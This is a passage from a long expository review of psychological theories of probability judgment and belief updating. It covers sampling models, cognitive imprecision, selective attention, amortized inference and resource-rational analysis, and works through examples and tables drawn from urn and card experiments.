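P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise biases all four estimates, but the total adds *m* twice and subtracts it twice, so it should still average zero. In their two experiments the total was very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. If people judged each probability by a rule of thumb, we would not expect their errors to cancel so closely. For particular pairs of events, however, Zhu and colleagues report that later work found small but predictable departures from zero.

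### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues arrive at the same average without assuming any misreading. They start by noting that simple counting gives absurd answers when the sample is small. A player who pictures one throw and sees it hit would conclude that she cannot miss, and somebody who has lost every lottery so far would conclude that winning is impossible. Taking more samples is impractical. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost sure of getting within two percentage points of the right answer.

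A sensible person with few samples would therefore moderate her estimate. In the Bayesian sampler she does this with a prior over probabilities, which describes how likely she thinks any given probability is before she samples. A single number, β, sets its shape. When β is 1, she considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. When it is smaller, she expects more values near the two ends. If she then draws *N* mental samples and the event happens in *S* of them, Bayes' rule makes her best estimate

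estimate = (*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

This is the ordinary proportion of successes after adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. If β is 1, a single successful throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1.

On average *S* is *N* times *p*, so

average estimate = [*N* / (*N* + 2β)] × *p* + β / (*N* + 2β)

This matches Costello and Watts's formula when the misreading rate *m* equals β/(*N* + 2β), because 1 − 2*m* is then *N*/(*N* + 2β). Noisy reading and careful correction therefore produce the same average, although they are quite different processes.

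If *N* = 5 and β = 1, the model is equivalent to a misreading rate of one in seven. Someone whose underlying belief is 96.7%, the exact answer to Edwards's problem, will then report (5 × 0.967 + 1)/7 on average, or about 83%. She can never report more than 6/7, or about 86%, because that is her estimate when all five samples agree.

A person who misreads one sample in seven and then simply counts also averages 83%, but her individual answers are very different.

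| Model, with five samples | Most extreme answer | Next answer | Anything lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampler | 86% (85% of the time) | 71% (14%) | 1% of the time |
| Misread samples | 100% (40% of the time) | 80% (40%) | 20% of the time |

The spread of people's answers therefore gives experimenters one way to tell the models apart.

The average alone also isn't enough to infer how many samples people draw, since it depends only on the ratio of β to *N*. Five samples with β at 1 give the same average as ten with β at 2. Zhu and colleagues estimated β independently, using data on how often English phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur and the percentages people attach to them. A β of 0.27 fitted best. With that value, a person who drew just one sample in Edwards's problem would answer 80% on average.

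Zhu and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that it makes estimates more accurate overall. If all probabilities are equally likely, correcting an estimate based on five samples reduces the expected squared error from 0.033 to 0.024. With one sample, the error falls much further, from 0.167 to 0.056. But when the right answer is extreme, such as 96.7%, correcting a five-sample estimate raises the expected squared error from 0.006 to 0.021, because the correction pulls the estimate away from that extreme.

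Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction isn't fully Bayesian either. Using the same prior for "A", "A and B" and "A but not B" is inconsistent, because the priors for the last two imply a different prior for the first. A consistent alternative is almost as easy to use. But if people used it and drew the same number of samples for each question, their estimates would obey probability theory on average, and people's actual estimates do not.

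### When "A and B" seems more likely than "A"

A day cannot be icy and frosty without being icy, so "icy and frosty" can never be more probable than "icy". People who judge it more probable commit the *conjunction fallacy*. Random variation between samples will sometimes reverse the order of two nearly equal estimates, but in some experiments people commit the fallacy most of the time, which random variation alone would not produce.

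Zhu and colleagues add the assumption that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction, because each imagined day takes longer to check for two things. Fewer samples mean a stronger correction towards 50%. Suppose somebody believes that 10% of days are icy and 8% are both icy and frosty. With β at 1, five samples for the first question and two for the second, her average estimates are

- icy: (5 × 0.10 + 1)/7 = 21%
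- icy and frosty: (2 × 0.08 + 1)/4 = 29%

Her beliefs about the weather are correct, but she still commits the conjunction fallacy. She will usually get the order right if the true probabilities are far apart. For example, if 60% of days are windy and 10% are windy and snowy, the same calculation gives average estimates of 57% and 30%. Costello and Watts obtain the same averages in a later version of their model by giving conjunctions a higher misreading rate.

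The assumption that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions has some independent support, since fewer samples would make estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, and people's estimates of conjunctions do. It fits less well with the finding that the conjunction fallacy is more common when people choose whether the conjunction or the single event is more likely than when they estimate each one. Someone comparing the two directly could use the same imagined days for both, and in any set of days, those that are both icy and frosty cannot outnumber those that are icy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may keep only a running tally rather than the samples themselves, and may draw fewer samples when they don't have to give a number.

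### From estimating a probability to revising a belief

These models mainly describe how people estimate probabilities, not how they revise beliefs. Costello and Watts state that their original model does not involve Bayes' theorem, and Zhu and colleagues focused on simple estimates rather than on how people combine evidence. Applying the models to urn experiments requires the further assumption that people can sample directly from the posterior.

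The Bayesian sampler treats a conditional probability like any other probability. A person asked how likely frost is on an icy day imagines icy days and counts the frosty ones. In Edwards's problem, she would imagine occasions when someone drew eight red chips and four blue, and count how often the urn was mostly red. The model therefore assumes that the prior and the chips have already had their full effect on which occasions come to mind, and that all the error arises when she turns a few samples into a number.

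With five samples and β at 1, urns of 70% and 30%, and equal priors, the predictions are as follows.

| Surplus of red chips | Bayes' rule | Average answer | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 64% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 97% | 83% | 0.48 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 86% | 0.11 |

The fall in *c* as the evidence gets stronger is one of the best-established results in urn research. The first value is also close to Benjamin's 0.70 for a single signal, but the choice of five samples was arbitrary.

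The model fits other results badly. If the error arises only after the evidence has had its full effect, two problems with the same correct answer should produce the same average response. But Griffin and Tversky's participants were less confident that a coin was biased towards heads after ten heads in seventeen spins than after three heads in three spins, although the correct answer is the same in both cases. With equal priors, the model also cannot produce overinference, which Phillips and Edwards found with the 55% bag.

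The model predicts that people can revise their beliefs slightly too much when the priors are unequal. If the mostly red urn has a prior probability of 90% and two blue chips come out, the correct answer is 62%, but a person who samples reports 59% on average.

It is also unclear why people would sample in a problem with only two hypotheses. Zhu and colleagues accept that people may reason in other ways about coins and dice. A defender could reply that a mind adapted to complicated problems uses the same method on simple ones, but this claim would need separate evidence.

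The assumption also raises a theoretical difficulty, because a person would seem to need the posterior probabilities before they could draw samples in proportion to them. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that working out those probabilities amounts to solving the original problem.

### Searching step by step

Dasgupta and colleagues borrow a solution from statistics called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In their model, a person moves from one possible explanation to another without needing to calculate a total over all of them. For example, a person considering a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue would move from one possible diagnosis to another.

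1. Start with one explanation, such as stomach flu.
2. Think of another, usually a similar one.
3. Compare the two. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move to it only some of the time. For instance, if it is half as probable, move half of the time.
4. Count the current explanation as a sample, even if it is the same as the last one, and return to step 2.

After enough steps, the share of samples at each explanation approaches its posterior probability. The starting point strongly affects a short search, however, because each sample depends on the one before. This would explain *anchoring*, the tendency of an arbitrary starting number to influence people's estimates.

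It would also explain *unpacking effects*, in which mentioning examples changes how probable a category seems. "A gastrointestinal disease" means the same as "food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease". But the second wording starts the search at probable explanations, where it tends to stay, so gastrointestinal diseases make up more of the sample. If the examples are gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which fit these symptoms less well, the search soon moves on, often to other kinds of disease. Typical examples should raise the estimate and atypical ones should lower it. Costello and Watts's model cannot explain why atypical examples lower the estimate, because misreading can only make the parts seem more probable than the whole.

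To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues asked 59 people about objects in a scene that they could not see. Participants were told, for example, that the scene contained a table, and they judged the probability that it also contained an object starting with C. Some were given typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C"), some were given untypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe), and some were given none. Typical examples raised estimates, and untypical ones lowered them.

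In a second experiment, with 180 people, the researchers kept the same examples but changed the visible object, so that a crosswalk was typical in a scene with a road and atypical in one with a sink. Atypical examples again lowered estimates, but typical ones did not raise them.

Shorter searches should produce larger effects. The researchers repeated the first experiment with a limit of five seconds instead of twenty, and then with digits to remember. The number of samples that best fitted the answers fell from 230 to 170 and 110 respectively. But the fits also changed the number of hidden objects that people were assumed to consider, so these figures do not measure the length of the search directly. The shorter time limit increased only the effect of typical examples, while remembering digits increased only the effect of untypical ones. The 230 samples aren't comparable with the five used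 above, because many steps in a search return the same explanation.

This kind of search can make evidence move a belief in the wrong direction. In one simulation, Dasgupta and colleagues added that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer. This should slightly raise the probability of a gastrointestinal disease, but it also started the search at stomach cancer, an improbable explanation of the symptoms, and the estimate fell. Philip Fernbach and colleagues had found the same effect in people, who judged an outcome less likely after hearing evidence for a weak cause of it. Neither the Bayesian sampler nor Costello and Watts's model predicts this, because both distort only the estimate and leave the underlying belief intact.

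### Confidence and response times

Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, assume that mental samples depend on one another and that each takes time to generate. In their example, a cloud of 24 dots appears briefly on a screen. A viewer might be asked how many dots there were, whether there were more than 25, or how confident she is in her answer. In the model, she generates a series of possible numbers, such as 22, 23 and 26, and uses it to answer all these questions. How long she takes depends on how many numbers she generates.

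In an older theory, viewers add up noisy evidence from their senses until the total reaches a threshold, much as a Bayesian adds up the log odds of successive chips. The simplest version predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long on average, but in experiments they don't. In the newer model, most of the variation in people's answers comes from the sampling, not from noise in what they see. Because each sample resembles the one before, the model also predicts that answers will be related across trials. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project page describes experiments in which estimates and response times depended on many earlier responses, not only the most recent.

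The 2023 model applies a single process to probability estimates, numerical estimates, confidence intervals, choices, confidence and response times. It is meant to reproduce the general pattern of results for all six, not the exact size of the effects in any one task.

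## The view that people treat evidence as if it had its usual strength

In most sampling models, people take in the evidence correctly, and the error arises when they turn a few mental samples into a number. In another group of theories, the error comes from misjudging how strong the evidence is. Augenblick and colleagues observe that the direction of news is usually easier to judge than its size. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, and praise from a manager raises the chance of promotion, but few people could say by how much. Someone with no idea of the size would revise their beliefs by the same moderate amount every time, inferring too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence.

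### Estimating how far to move

Most people have at least a rough idea of how strong a piece of evidence is. In the model, a person estimates its strength, knows the estimate is rough, and so moves it towards the strength she would normally expect. This makes her more accurate overall. If most evidence is of moderate strength, an unusually high estimate is probably too high and an unusually low one is probably too low. But because she moves every estimate towards the same middle value, on average she still overestimates the strength of weak evidence and underestimates the strength of strong evidence.

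Noise of this kind in a person's internal estimate of a quantity is called *cognitive imprecision*. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive properties such as an object's weight or a light's brightness.

Let *S* be the strength of the evidence, measured as the size of its log likelihood ratio. One chip from a 70% urn has an *S* of 0.85, whichever colour it is. If both the strengths a person expects and the errors in her estimates follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, her average perception is

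perceived strength = *k* × *S*^β

The exponent β is the variance of the expected strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors, with both variances measured on the logarithmic scale. It is 1 when there are no errors and 0.5 when the errors vary as much as the expected strengths. The constant *k* depends mainly on the typical strength.

In Grether's formula, *c* is the perceived strength divided by the true one, so here

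*c* = *k* × *S*^(β − 1)

Since β is below 1, *c* falls as the evidence gets stronger. It passes through 1 at a single crossover point, where people respond correctly.

Only this formula requires the bell curves. Augenblick and colleagues prove that there is a single crossover under much weaker assumptions. The estimates must be right on average, tend to be higher for stronger evidence, and never be perfect. The person must also settle on a strength between the typical one and her estimate, but she need not use Bayes' rule to choose it.

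### Two experiments with cards

In March 2021, 500 people took part online in Study 1a, the first experiment. In each round, a computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. The participant then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. In most rounds, the share of spades in each deck equalled the share of diamonds in the other. The strength of the evidence from the card varied over 12 rounds, with 16 possible diagnosticities from 50.5% to 95.3%. Accurate answers improved the chance of a larger bonus.

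The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards. A participant might learn that 202 of 337 cards were spades, which is hard to convert to a percentage at a glance. The researchers chose these awkward numbers partly to create some uncertainty about the calculation.

They estimated *k* at 0.88 and β at 0.76, with a crossover at a diagnosticity of 64%. The 2023 draft and the published version give the same figures. A β of 0.76 implies that the variance of the errors is about a third that of the strengths.

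Study 1b, run with another 500 people in March 2024, gave a *k* of 0.89, a β of 0.61 and a crossover at 68%. The table shows what both sets of estimates imply for a single card when the priors are equal and the correct answer is therefore the diagnosticity.

| Correct answer | Answer implied by Study 1a | *c* | Answer implied by Study 1b | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.90 | 53.1% | 3.12 |
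| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 | 58.3% | 1.66 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.09 | 62.6% | 1.27 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.92 | 69.1% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.81 | 74.8% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 | 80.8% | 0.65 |

According to the Study 1a estimates, people treat a 51% signal as nearly twice as strong as it is, and a 90% signal as if it were an 83% signal. The overinference is tiny in percentage points, much smaller than the underinference, but someone who receives many weak signals could still end up far too confident because the small excesses add up.

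Study 1a found clear overinference below 60%, the range that earlier single-signal experiments had left out. It found clear underinference from about two-thirds upwards and no clear bias in between.

In 72 rounds the two decks had the same composition, so the card was uninformative, and 96% of the answers were exactly 50%. This suggests that participants did not simply feel obliged to change their answer. Rounding could explain part of the effect for the weakest cards. Someone who prefers whole numbers and wants to move up from 50% has to say at least 51%, which is twice the correct movement for a 50.5% signal. But rounding cannot explain overinference at 55%, and the results were similar when the prior was 33.3% instead of 50%.

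Study 1b varied the prior by showing participants two, three or four equally likely decks, so the prior for the green deck was a half, a third or a quarter. The other decks all had the same composition, which differed from the green deck's. Participants again overinferred from weak cards and underinferred from strong ones. They gave the prior a weight of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the estimation method, far above the average *d* of 0.60 in Benjamin's one-shot data. Seeing the prior as a number of decks may have made it harder to ignore.

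If noisy estimates cause the bias, harder problems should make it worse. Some rounds of Study 1a used decks that were not mirror images, which makes the calculation harder, and β fell to 0.56 in those rounds.

The model does not explain why people neglect sample size. In Study 1a, participants responded less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. This shortfall was about the same at every strength, so it seems to be a separate effect.

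It is also unclear what people are estimating when the priors are equal and they have seen only one chip, because the correct answer already appears in the question. Any noise in their answers must come from not knowing how to use that figure.

### Variable answers and uncertain people

The model predicts that people with noisier estimates will show more of the bias. Nobody can observe the noise directly, so Augenblick and colleagues used several indirect measures. The bias was larger in earlier rounds and among people whose *c* varied more from question to question. In Study 1a, it was also larger among people who did worse on a short test of whether they check their first intuition.

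The first of these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because the bias alone makes *c* vary. A person who followed the Study 1a curve exactly, with no randomness, would have a *c* of 1.90 for a 51% card and 0.73 for a 90% card, whereas a perfect Bayesian's would always be 1. The researchers compared each answer with the variation in the same person's other answers, but those answers contain the same bias. A cleaner test would be to ask people the same question repeatedly and see how much their answers change.

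Asking people how sure they are avoids this difficulty. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) had participants solve a problem and then state how certain they were that the best possible answer was close to their own. This measures doubt about one's own reasoning rather than about the world. A person can be certain that the right answer to an urn problem is 70% and still be unsure which urn was chosen.

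Enke and Graeber found that people with more of this *cognitive uncertainty* gave more compressed answers, which changed less than they should when the probabilities in the problem changed. This held for choices between gambles, judgments about urns and forecasts of economic variables. Answers were also more compressed when the researchers made the problem harder, which suggests that difficulty causes the compression. Without that result, the pattern might be explained by hesitant people being worse at arithmetic.

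Augenblick and colleagues asked participants a similar question in Study 1b. People who were less certain appeared to overinfer more from weak cards and underinfer more from strong ones. The estimate was less than two standard errors from zero, so the relationship could be due to chance.

The two theories differ on what uncertain people's answers are pulled towards. In Enke and Graeber's model, an uncertain person stays too close to her prior, so on average she infers too little. Augenblick and colleagues think this is right when people cannot tell which way the evidence points, but that when people can tell, their answers are pulled towards the one that evidence of typical strength would justify. If the priors are equal and the second theory's crossover from inferring too much to inferring too little is at 64%, both theories predict an answer below 90% after a 90% signal. After a 55% signal,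 the first theory predicts an answer below 55% and the second predicts one above it. In the card experiments, people's answers were above 55%.

Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether people misjudge probabilities in general, treating any probability near 50% in some special way. They used the decks that were not mirror images, in which a card can be about 50% probable under one hypothesis but still be informative because it is much more or less probable under the other. A likelihood near 50% had no systematic effect on people's answers, which suggests that they misjudge the strength of the signal rather than the probabilities behind it.

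### Where the usual strength comes from

The theory needs to specify the typical strength of evidence to predict where people will switch from overinference to underinference. Augenblick and colleagues admit that they offer only a high-level account of that strength.

People might learn the usual strength of evidence during the experiment. The crossover in Study 1a, at a strength of 0.58, fell in the middle of the 16 strengths used, with eight at 0.5 or lower and eight at 0.75 or higher. But the bias was largest in the early rounds, before participants could have learned the range. Their responses to strong cards also agreed with those in older experiments that had used no weak signals, although people who had adjusted to strong signals should have had a higher crossover.

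People might instead get their idea of typical strength from past experience with similar news. Augenblick and colleagues cite Kwon and Tang, who found more overreaction in financial markets to categories of news that had sometimes been followed by extreme outcomes. A few memorable cases may lead people to expect stronger evidence from the whole category.

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that the way a researcher asks for probabilities creates an uninformative default, which affects the probabilities people report. The effect appeared in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. So when people seem to treat evidence as if it had its usual strength, some of the effect could come from the default created by the question.

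### Attending to one hypothesis

The card experiments involved only two possibilities. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) argue that cognitive imprecision is not enough to explain how people update when there are more. In their model, a person first simplifies the problem by focusing on the hypothesis that the evidence brings to mind most strongly, which is the one that makes the evidence most probable compared with the others. This makes her overrate that hypothesis, but she then revises her belief imprecisely, which makes her respond too weakly. Whether she revises too much or too little overall depends on which effect is larger.

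In their example, an investor sees the price of an asset rise. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising and a bad one has a 30% chance. A more complicated version adds three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%. All the types are equally likely at the start.

A made-up rule shows why the number of types matters. Suppose the investor gives the good asset three times its proper weight, then moves only halfway from her old belief to the new one. We can measure her reaction by how much she raises her estimate of the chance of another rise, which starts at 50% in both versions.

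| Number of types | Bayes' rule | With triple weight on "good" | After moving half of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +8 points | +15 points | +7.5 points |
| 5 | +4 points | +9.7 points | +4.9 points |

She updates her beliefs too little when there are two possible asset types and too much when there are five. When intermediate types are possible, a price rise is weaker evidence about the asset's true quality, but it still draws her attention to the best type.

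Ba and colleagues tested this with bags of coloured balls, varying the number of bags from two to 11. With two equally likely bags, people generally revised their beliefs too little. With three, most people revised too much, whichever mixture of colours the researchers used. The share of people who revised too much and the average size of the excess both rose steadily up to 11 bags. People also revised more excessively when the balls were less diagnostic, and when the prior favoured bags with intermediate mixtures.

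Cognitive imprecision alone fitted the answers for two bags, but it fitted less well with three or more. A model combining it with selective attention fitted the data much better than either mechanism did by itself. A model with two mechanisms can fit a wider range of data, so the researchers also tested it on artificial data. It fitted these badly, as it should, and was only slightly more flexible than the models with one mechanism.

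Ba and colleagues point out that selective attention can also produce greater overreaction to weaker signals when there are only two hypotheses. The decline in *c* with signal strength in the card experiments therefore doesn't by itself show that imprecision is the cause.

They also varied the priors in problems with two bags. People revised too much after a surprising ball, one that pointed to the less likely bag, and too little after an expected one. The model predicts this, but so does ordinary base-rate neglect. Benjamin's average weights for one-shot problems are 0.70 for a single signal (*c*) and 0.60 for the prior (*d*). A person with these weights and a prior of 80% falls to 56% after a 70% signal that contradicts her prior, while Bayes' rule prescribes 63%. After a 60% signal that supports her prior, she falls to 75% when she should rise to 86%. Ba and colleagues' model also allows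 this movement in the wrong direction, but base-rate neglect can produce it without selective attention.

### Neglecting more than one feature

The strength of real evidence often depends on several things at once. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, apply the idea of shrinking towards a typical value to each of these features separately. The person's impression of each feature is

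attention × true value + (1 − attention) × default value

where attention runs from 0 to 1. She pays more attention to features that are useful, easy to process or highly variable. The defaults come from her experience of similar problems, with extra weight on whatever distinguishes those problems from others.

Their main example is a firm whose monthly profits are known. A good firm has higher average profits than a bad one. Profits also have some *persistence*, the share of an unusual result that carries over to the following month. When persistence is higher, a surprisingly high profit is weaker evidence that the firm is good, because this month's profit depends more on last month's. But it should raise the forecast for next month by more, because more of the surprise will carry over.

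Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, the slides of an earlier talk, give the formula for inference. With persistence ρ, a surprise of ε standard deviations and a particular gap between the two kinds of firm,

strength = (1 − ρ)ε + (1 − ρ)²/2

Suppose someone judges the surprise accurately but pays no attention to persistence, and always assumes that it is 0.6.

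| True persistence | Surprise | Correct strength | Perceived strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

The evidence in the second and third rows is almost equally strong, yet she treats one as more than four times as strong as it is and underestimates the other. The strength of the evidence determines which error people make when there is a single feature, but not when there are two, because the error then depends on why the evidence is strong or weak.

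The first two rows show the reversal that Bastianello and Imas emphasize. When persistence is 0.9, she overinfers from both surprises, by 0.67 for the stronger one and 0.13 for the weaker one. Neglecting persistence makes her too sensitive to the size of the surprise. But the reversal depends on measuring the error as a difference. As a ratio, which is how *c* measures it, the error is still larger for the weaker signal. Both signals are also fairly weak by the standards of the card experiments, since a strength of 0.21 corresponds to a diagnosticity of 55%.

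In the experiment, each participant answered 12 rounds of questions, either inferring whether a firm was good or forecasting its profits. Persistence was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the surprises ranged from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations. As persistence rose, people inferred more and revised their forecasts less, relative to the correct amount. Both results show the usual pattern of overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence.

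| Task | Default persistence | Attention to persistence | Attention to the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forecasting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In both tasks, participants paid less attention to persistence than to the size of the surprise, and their errors varied more with persistence. They also showed the predicted reversal, in which larger surprises led to more overreaction.

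Bastianello and Imas then drew some participants' attention to persistence by adding comprehension questions about it and asking for examples of lasting and short-lived changes from their own experience. These participants' responses became more sensitive to persistence and less sensitive to the size of the surprise, as one would expect if the two compete for limited attention. This is better evidence for the theory than the fitted values, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

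The defaults could also explain why people in Fan and colleagues' experiment revised their forecasts too much and their inferences too little after the same evidence. Bastianello and Imas asked participants which process came to mind, and found that they associated inference with coin flips and forecasting with company profits. Coin flips have no persistence, but people may expect a company's good month to continue. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, participants who repeated the last growth figure as their forecast behaved as if persistence were 1.

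These defaults are not very stable. Bastianello and Imas asked about a firm's long-run profits in both surveys. They worded the question as one about an average in the inference survey, where the implied default was 0.1, and as one about the long run in the forecasting survey, where it was 0.9. The difference supports the claim that different wordings bring different experiences to mind. But 0.1 is far from the 0.6 they estimated from the other inference questions. If the default can change this much between questions in the same survey, the theory needs a way to predict it in advance.

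### Learning from past problems

Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman (2020) propose in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* that people learn through practice to go straight from evidence to an approximate answer instead of working out each inference from scratch, much as a doctor who has treated hundreds of coughs no longer considers every possible cause. Computer scientists call this *amortized inference* because the computation used in the original learning is spread over many later problems.

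The theory represents this ability as a *recognition model*, a small neural network that receives the prior and the evidence and produces a posterior. Training adjusts the network until its posteriors are as close as possible, on average, to the correct ones. A large enough network could learn to follow Bayes' rule almost perfectly, but a small one lacks the capacity, so it becomes accurate on common problems and treats rare ones as though they were similar to the common ones.

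A simplified calculation, without a network, shows how this can bias the answers. Suppose a person can register the log odds of the prior and of the evidence only with errors, each with a variance of 0.5. Both quantities average zero over the problems she has practised on. To minimize her squared error, she should give each a weight of

variance in past problems / (variance in past problems + 0.5)

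This is the same kind of ratio as β in the model of Augenblick and colleagues. If the priors in her past problems had a variance of 4 and the evidence 0.25, she gives the prior a weight of 0.89 and the evidence 0.33. Someone whose past problems had these variances swapped gives the prior a weight of 0.33 and the evidence 0.89.

Both people then get a problem in which the prior for the mostly red urn is 70% and a single blue chip is drawn from urns split 70 to 30. The prior and the chip cancel, so the correct answer is 50%. On average, the first person's estimate is close to 62% and the second's is close to 38%. The first person looks conservative and the second seems to neglect base rates, but both learned in the same way, and each underuses whichever source was less informative in the past.

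Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment with urns. One group of participants saw problems with informative priors and weak evidence, and came to underuse the evidence. The other group, whose problems had weak priors and informative evidence, came to underuse the prior. The researchers could therefore produce either of the two classic errors by changing the mix of problems.

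A fixed rule for weighing evidence, or a general habit of judging by resemblance, would not predict this result. But people could produce it without anything like a trained network. A participant who notices that the prior is usually close to 50% may decide to stop reading it, and her answers would show the same neglect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether people remember the prior they failed to use.

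The theory's predictions depend on how informative priors and evidence are in everyday life, which researchers have not measured. The theory can explain why people barely respond to a sample of 40 marked cards and 20 others, since evidence that strong is rare in everyday life and people would treat it like the more moderate evidence they know. It can also explain why people ignored the proportion of engineers in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, if a description of a person is usually more informative than the make-up of the group. Both assumptions are plausible, but without measurements to test them, the theory could account for whichever bias an experiment finds.

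An older result fits the theory without any such assumption. Feedback had taught Donnell and Du Charme's participants not to underinfer, but they then overinferred in a new type of problem. They had adapted to the problems they practised on and applied what they had learned where it no longer worked.

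## The view that biases are the best use of limited computation

Several of the theories above treat an error as a sensible response to a limitation. Somebody who draws only five mental samples is right to correct her estimate towards 50%, and somebody trained only on certain problems is right to treat a new one like those she knows. But these theories mostly take the limitation as given. *Resource-rational* theories also account for the effort of drawing more samples or thinking for longer. If the extra accuracy isn't worth that effort, a biased answer may be the best one available to her.

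### From Simon to Russell and Subramanian

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot choose the best action by considering every consequence. In chess, that would mean examining about 10^120 possible continuations. Simon wanted a theory of rationality that took such limits into account, which he called *bounded rationality*. One strategy he proposed was *satisficing*, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, she may take it without looking at the remaining five.

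Simon's principle does not determine which shortcut a person should use, or how good is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths complain that researchers who followed Tversky and Kahneman often used "bounded rationality" loosely, blaming errors on limited minds without specifying the limits. Infinitely many mental procedures fit an explanation that vague.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed subtracting what is lost by deliberating from the value of the action it leads to. But working out how long to deliberate also takes deliberation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this problem in 1995 by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a particular machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. The machine can run such a program without having to make this comparison itself.

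Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people. Evolution, childhood development and learning take the place of the programmer, so people can use an efficient procedure without having worked out that it is efficient.

### The definition

A resource-rational procedure is the one, among all those a person's brain can run, with the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of computing it

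The result can be a decision, a judgment or a revised belief. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources. The brain's limits also restrict which procedures are available. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that counting and recalling memories are basic operations for people, but applying Bayes' theorem is not.

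Edwards's problem of the eight red chips and four blue ones illustrates how a bias can be the best use of limited computation. Suppose a participant's pay is one dollar minus the squared error of her answer, and she can choose among three procedures, each with a made-up penalty for effort.

| Procedure | Answer | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 50% | 75.0 cents | 0 | 75.0 cents |
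| Report the share of red chips | 67% | 87.8 cents | 1 cent | 86.8 cents |
| Apply Bayes' rule | 97% | 96.8 cents | 15 cents | 81.8 cents |

Her best procedure is to report the share of red chips, although this answer is 30 points too low. Bayes' rule would be best only if applying it took her less than about ten cents' worth of effort.

We have to judge a procedure on all the problems a person uses it for. After a single red chip, the share of red chips is 100% and the correct answer is 70%. Someone who reports the share can expect 70 cents, less than the 75 cents she would get for keeping the prior. So the best procedure depends on how often she sees large samples and how often single chips. Lieder and Griffiths add that nobody knows their environment perfectly, so in the last version of their definition, a procedure needs to be best only given the information that evolution and experience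 have supplied.

As early as 1961, the economist George Stigler analysed how long a shopper should keep comparing prices when each visit to another shop takes time. His model assumes that she can work out the answer without spending any time or effort on thinking. Resource-rational theories also count the time and effort of thinking, which favours simple rules over careful optimization.

### The five steps

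Lieder and Griffiths turn the definition into a method for constructing theories of how people think.

1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Propose which procedures the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
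5. If the two differ, revise the assumptions about the problem or about the mind and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The psychologist John Anderson introduced a similar method, called *rational analysis*, in 1990. He tried to predict behaviour from people's goals and surroundings, while assuming as few mental limits as possible. Resource-rational analysis mainly adds the second step, which makes those limits part of the problem.

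The third step can produce procedures that psychologists had not thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer program that searched for the best way to choose between several bets when looking up each payoff has a cost. When the stakes were small and one outcome was very likely, the program found a new rule, which was to look only at what each bet pays if the likely outcome occurs and take the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this rule in the kind of problem for which it was best. This is better evidence for the method than an explanation of a familiar bias, because the analysis produced the rule before anyone had noticed it in people.

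### How many samples are worth drawing

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied the same reasoning to mental sampling. In one of their examples, a driver going to the airport must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She imagines how the traffic might be, notes which route would be faster, and perhaps repeats this a few times before taking the route that was faster more often.

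Let *p* be the probability, according to everything she knows, that the bridge is faster, and suppose it is 70%. Let *q* be the probability that most of her samples favour the bridge. She is right if she picks the bridge and it is faster, or picks the tunnel and that is faster, so

probability of a correct choice = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)

With one sample, *q* is also 70%, and she chooses correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three samples, *q* rises to 78% and her accuracy to 61%. Even with unlimited samples she would be right only 70% of the time, because the traffic itself is uncertain.

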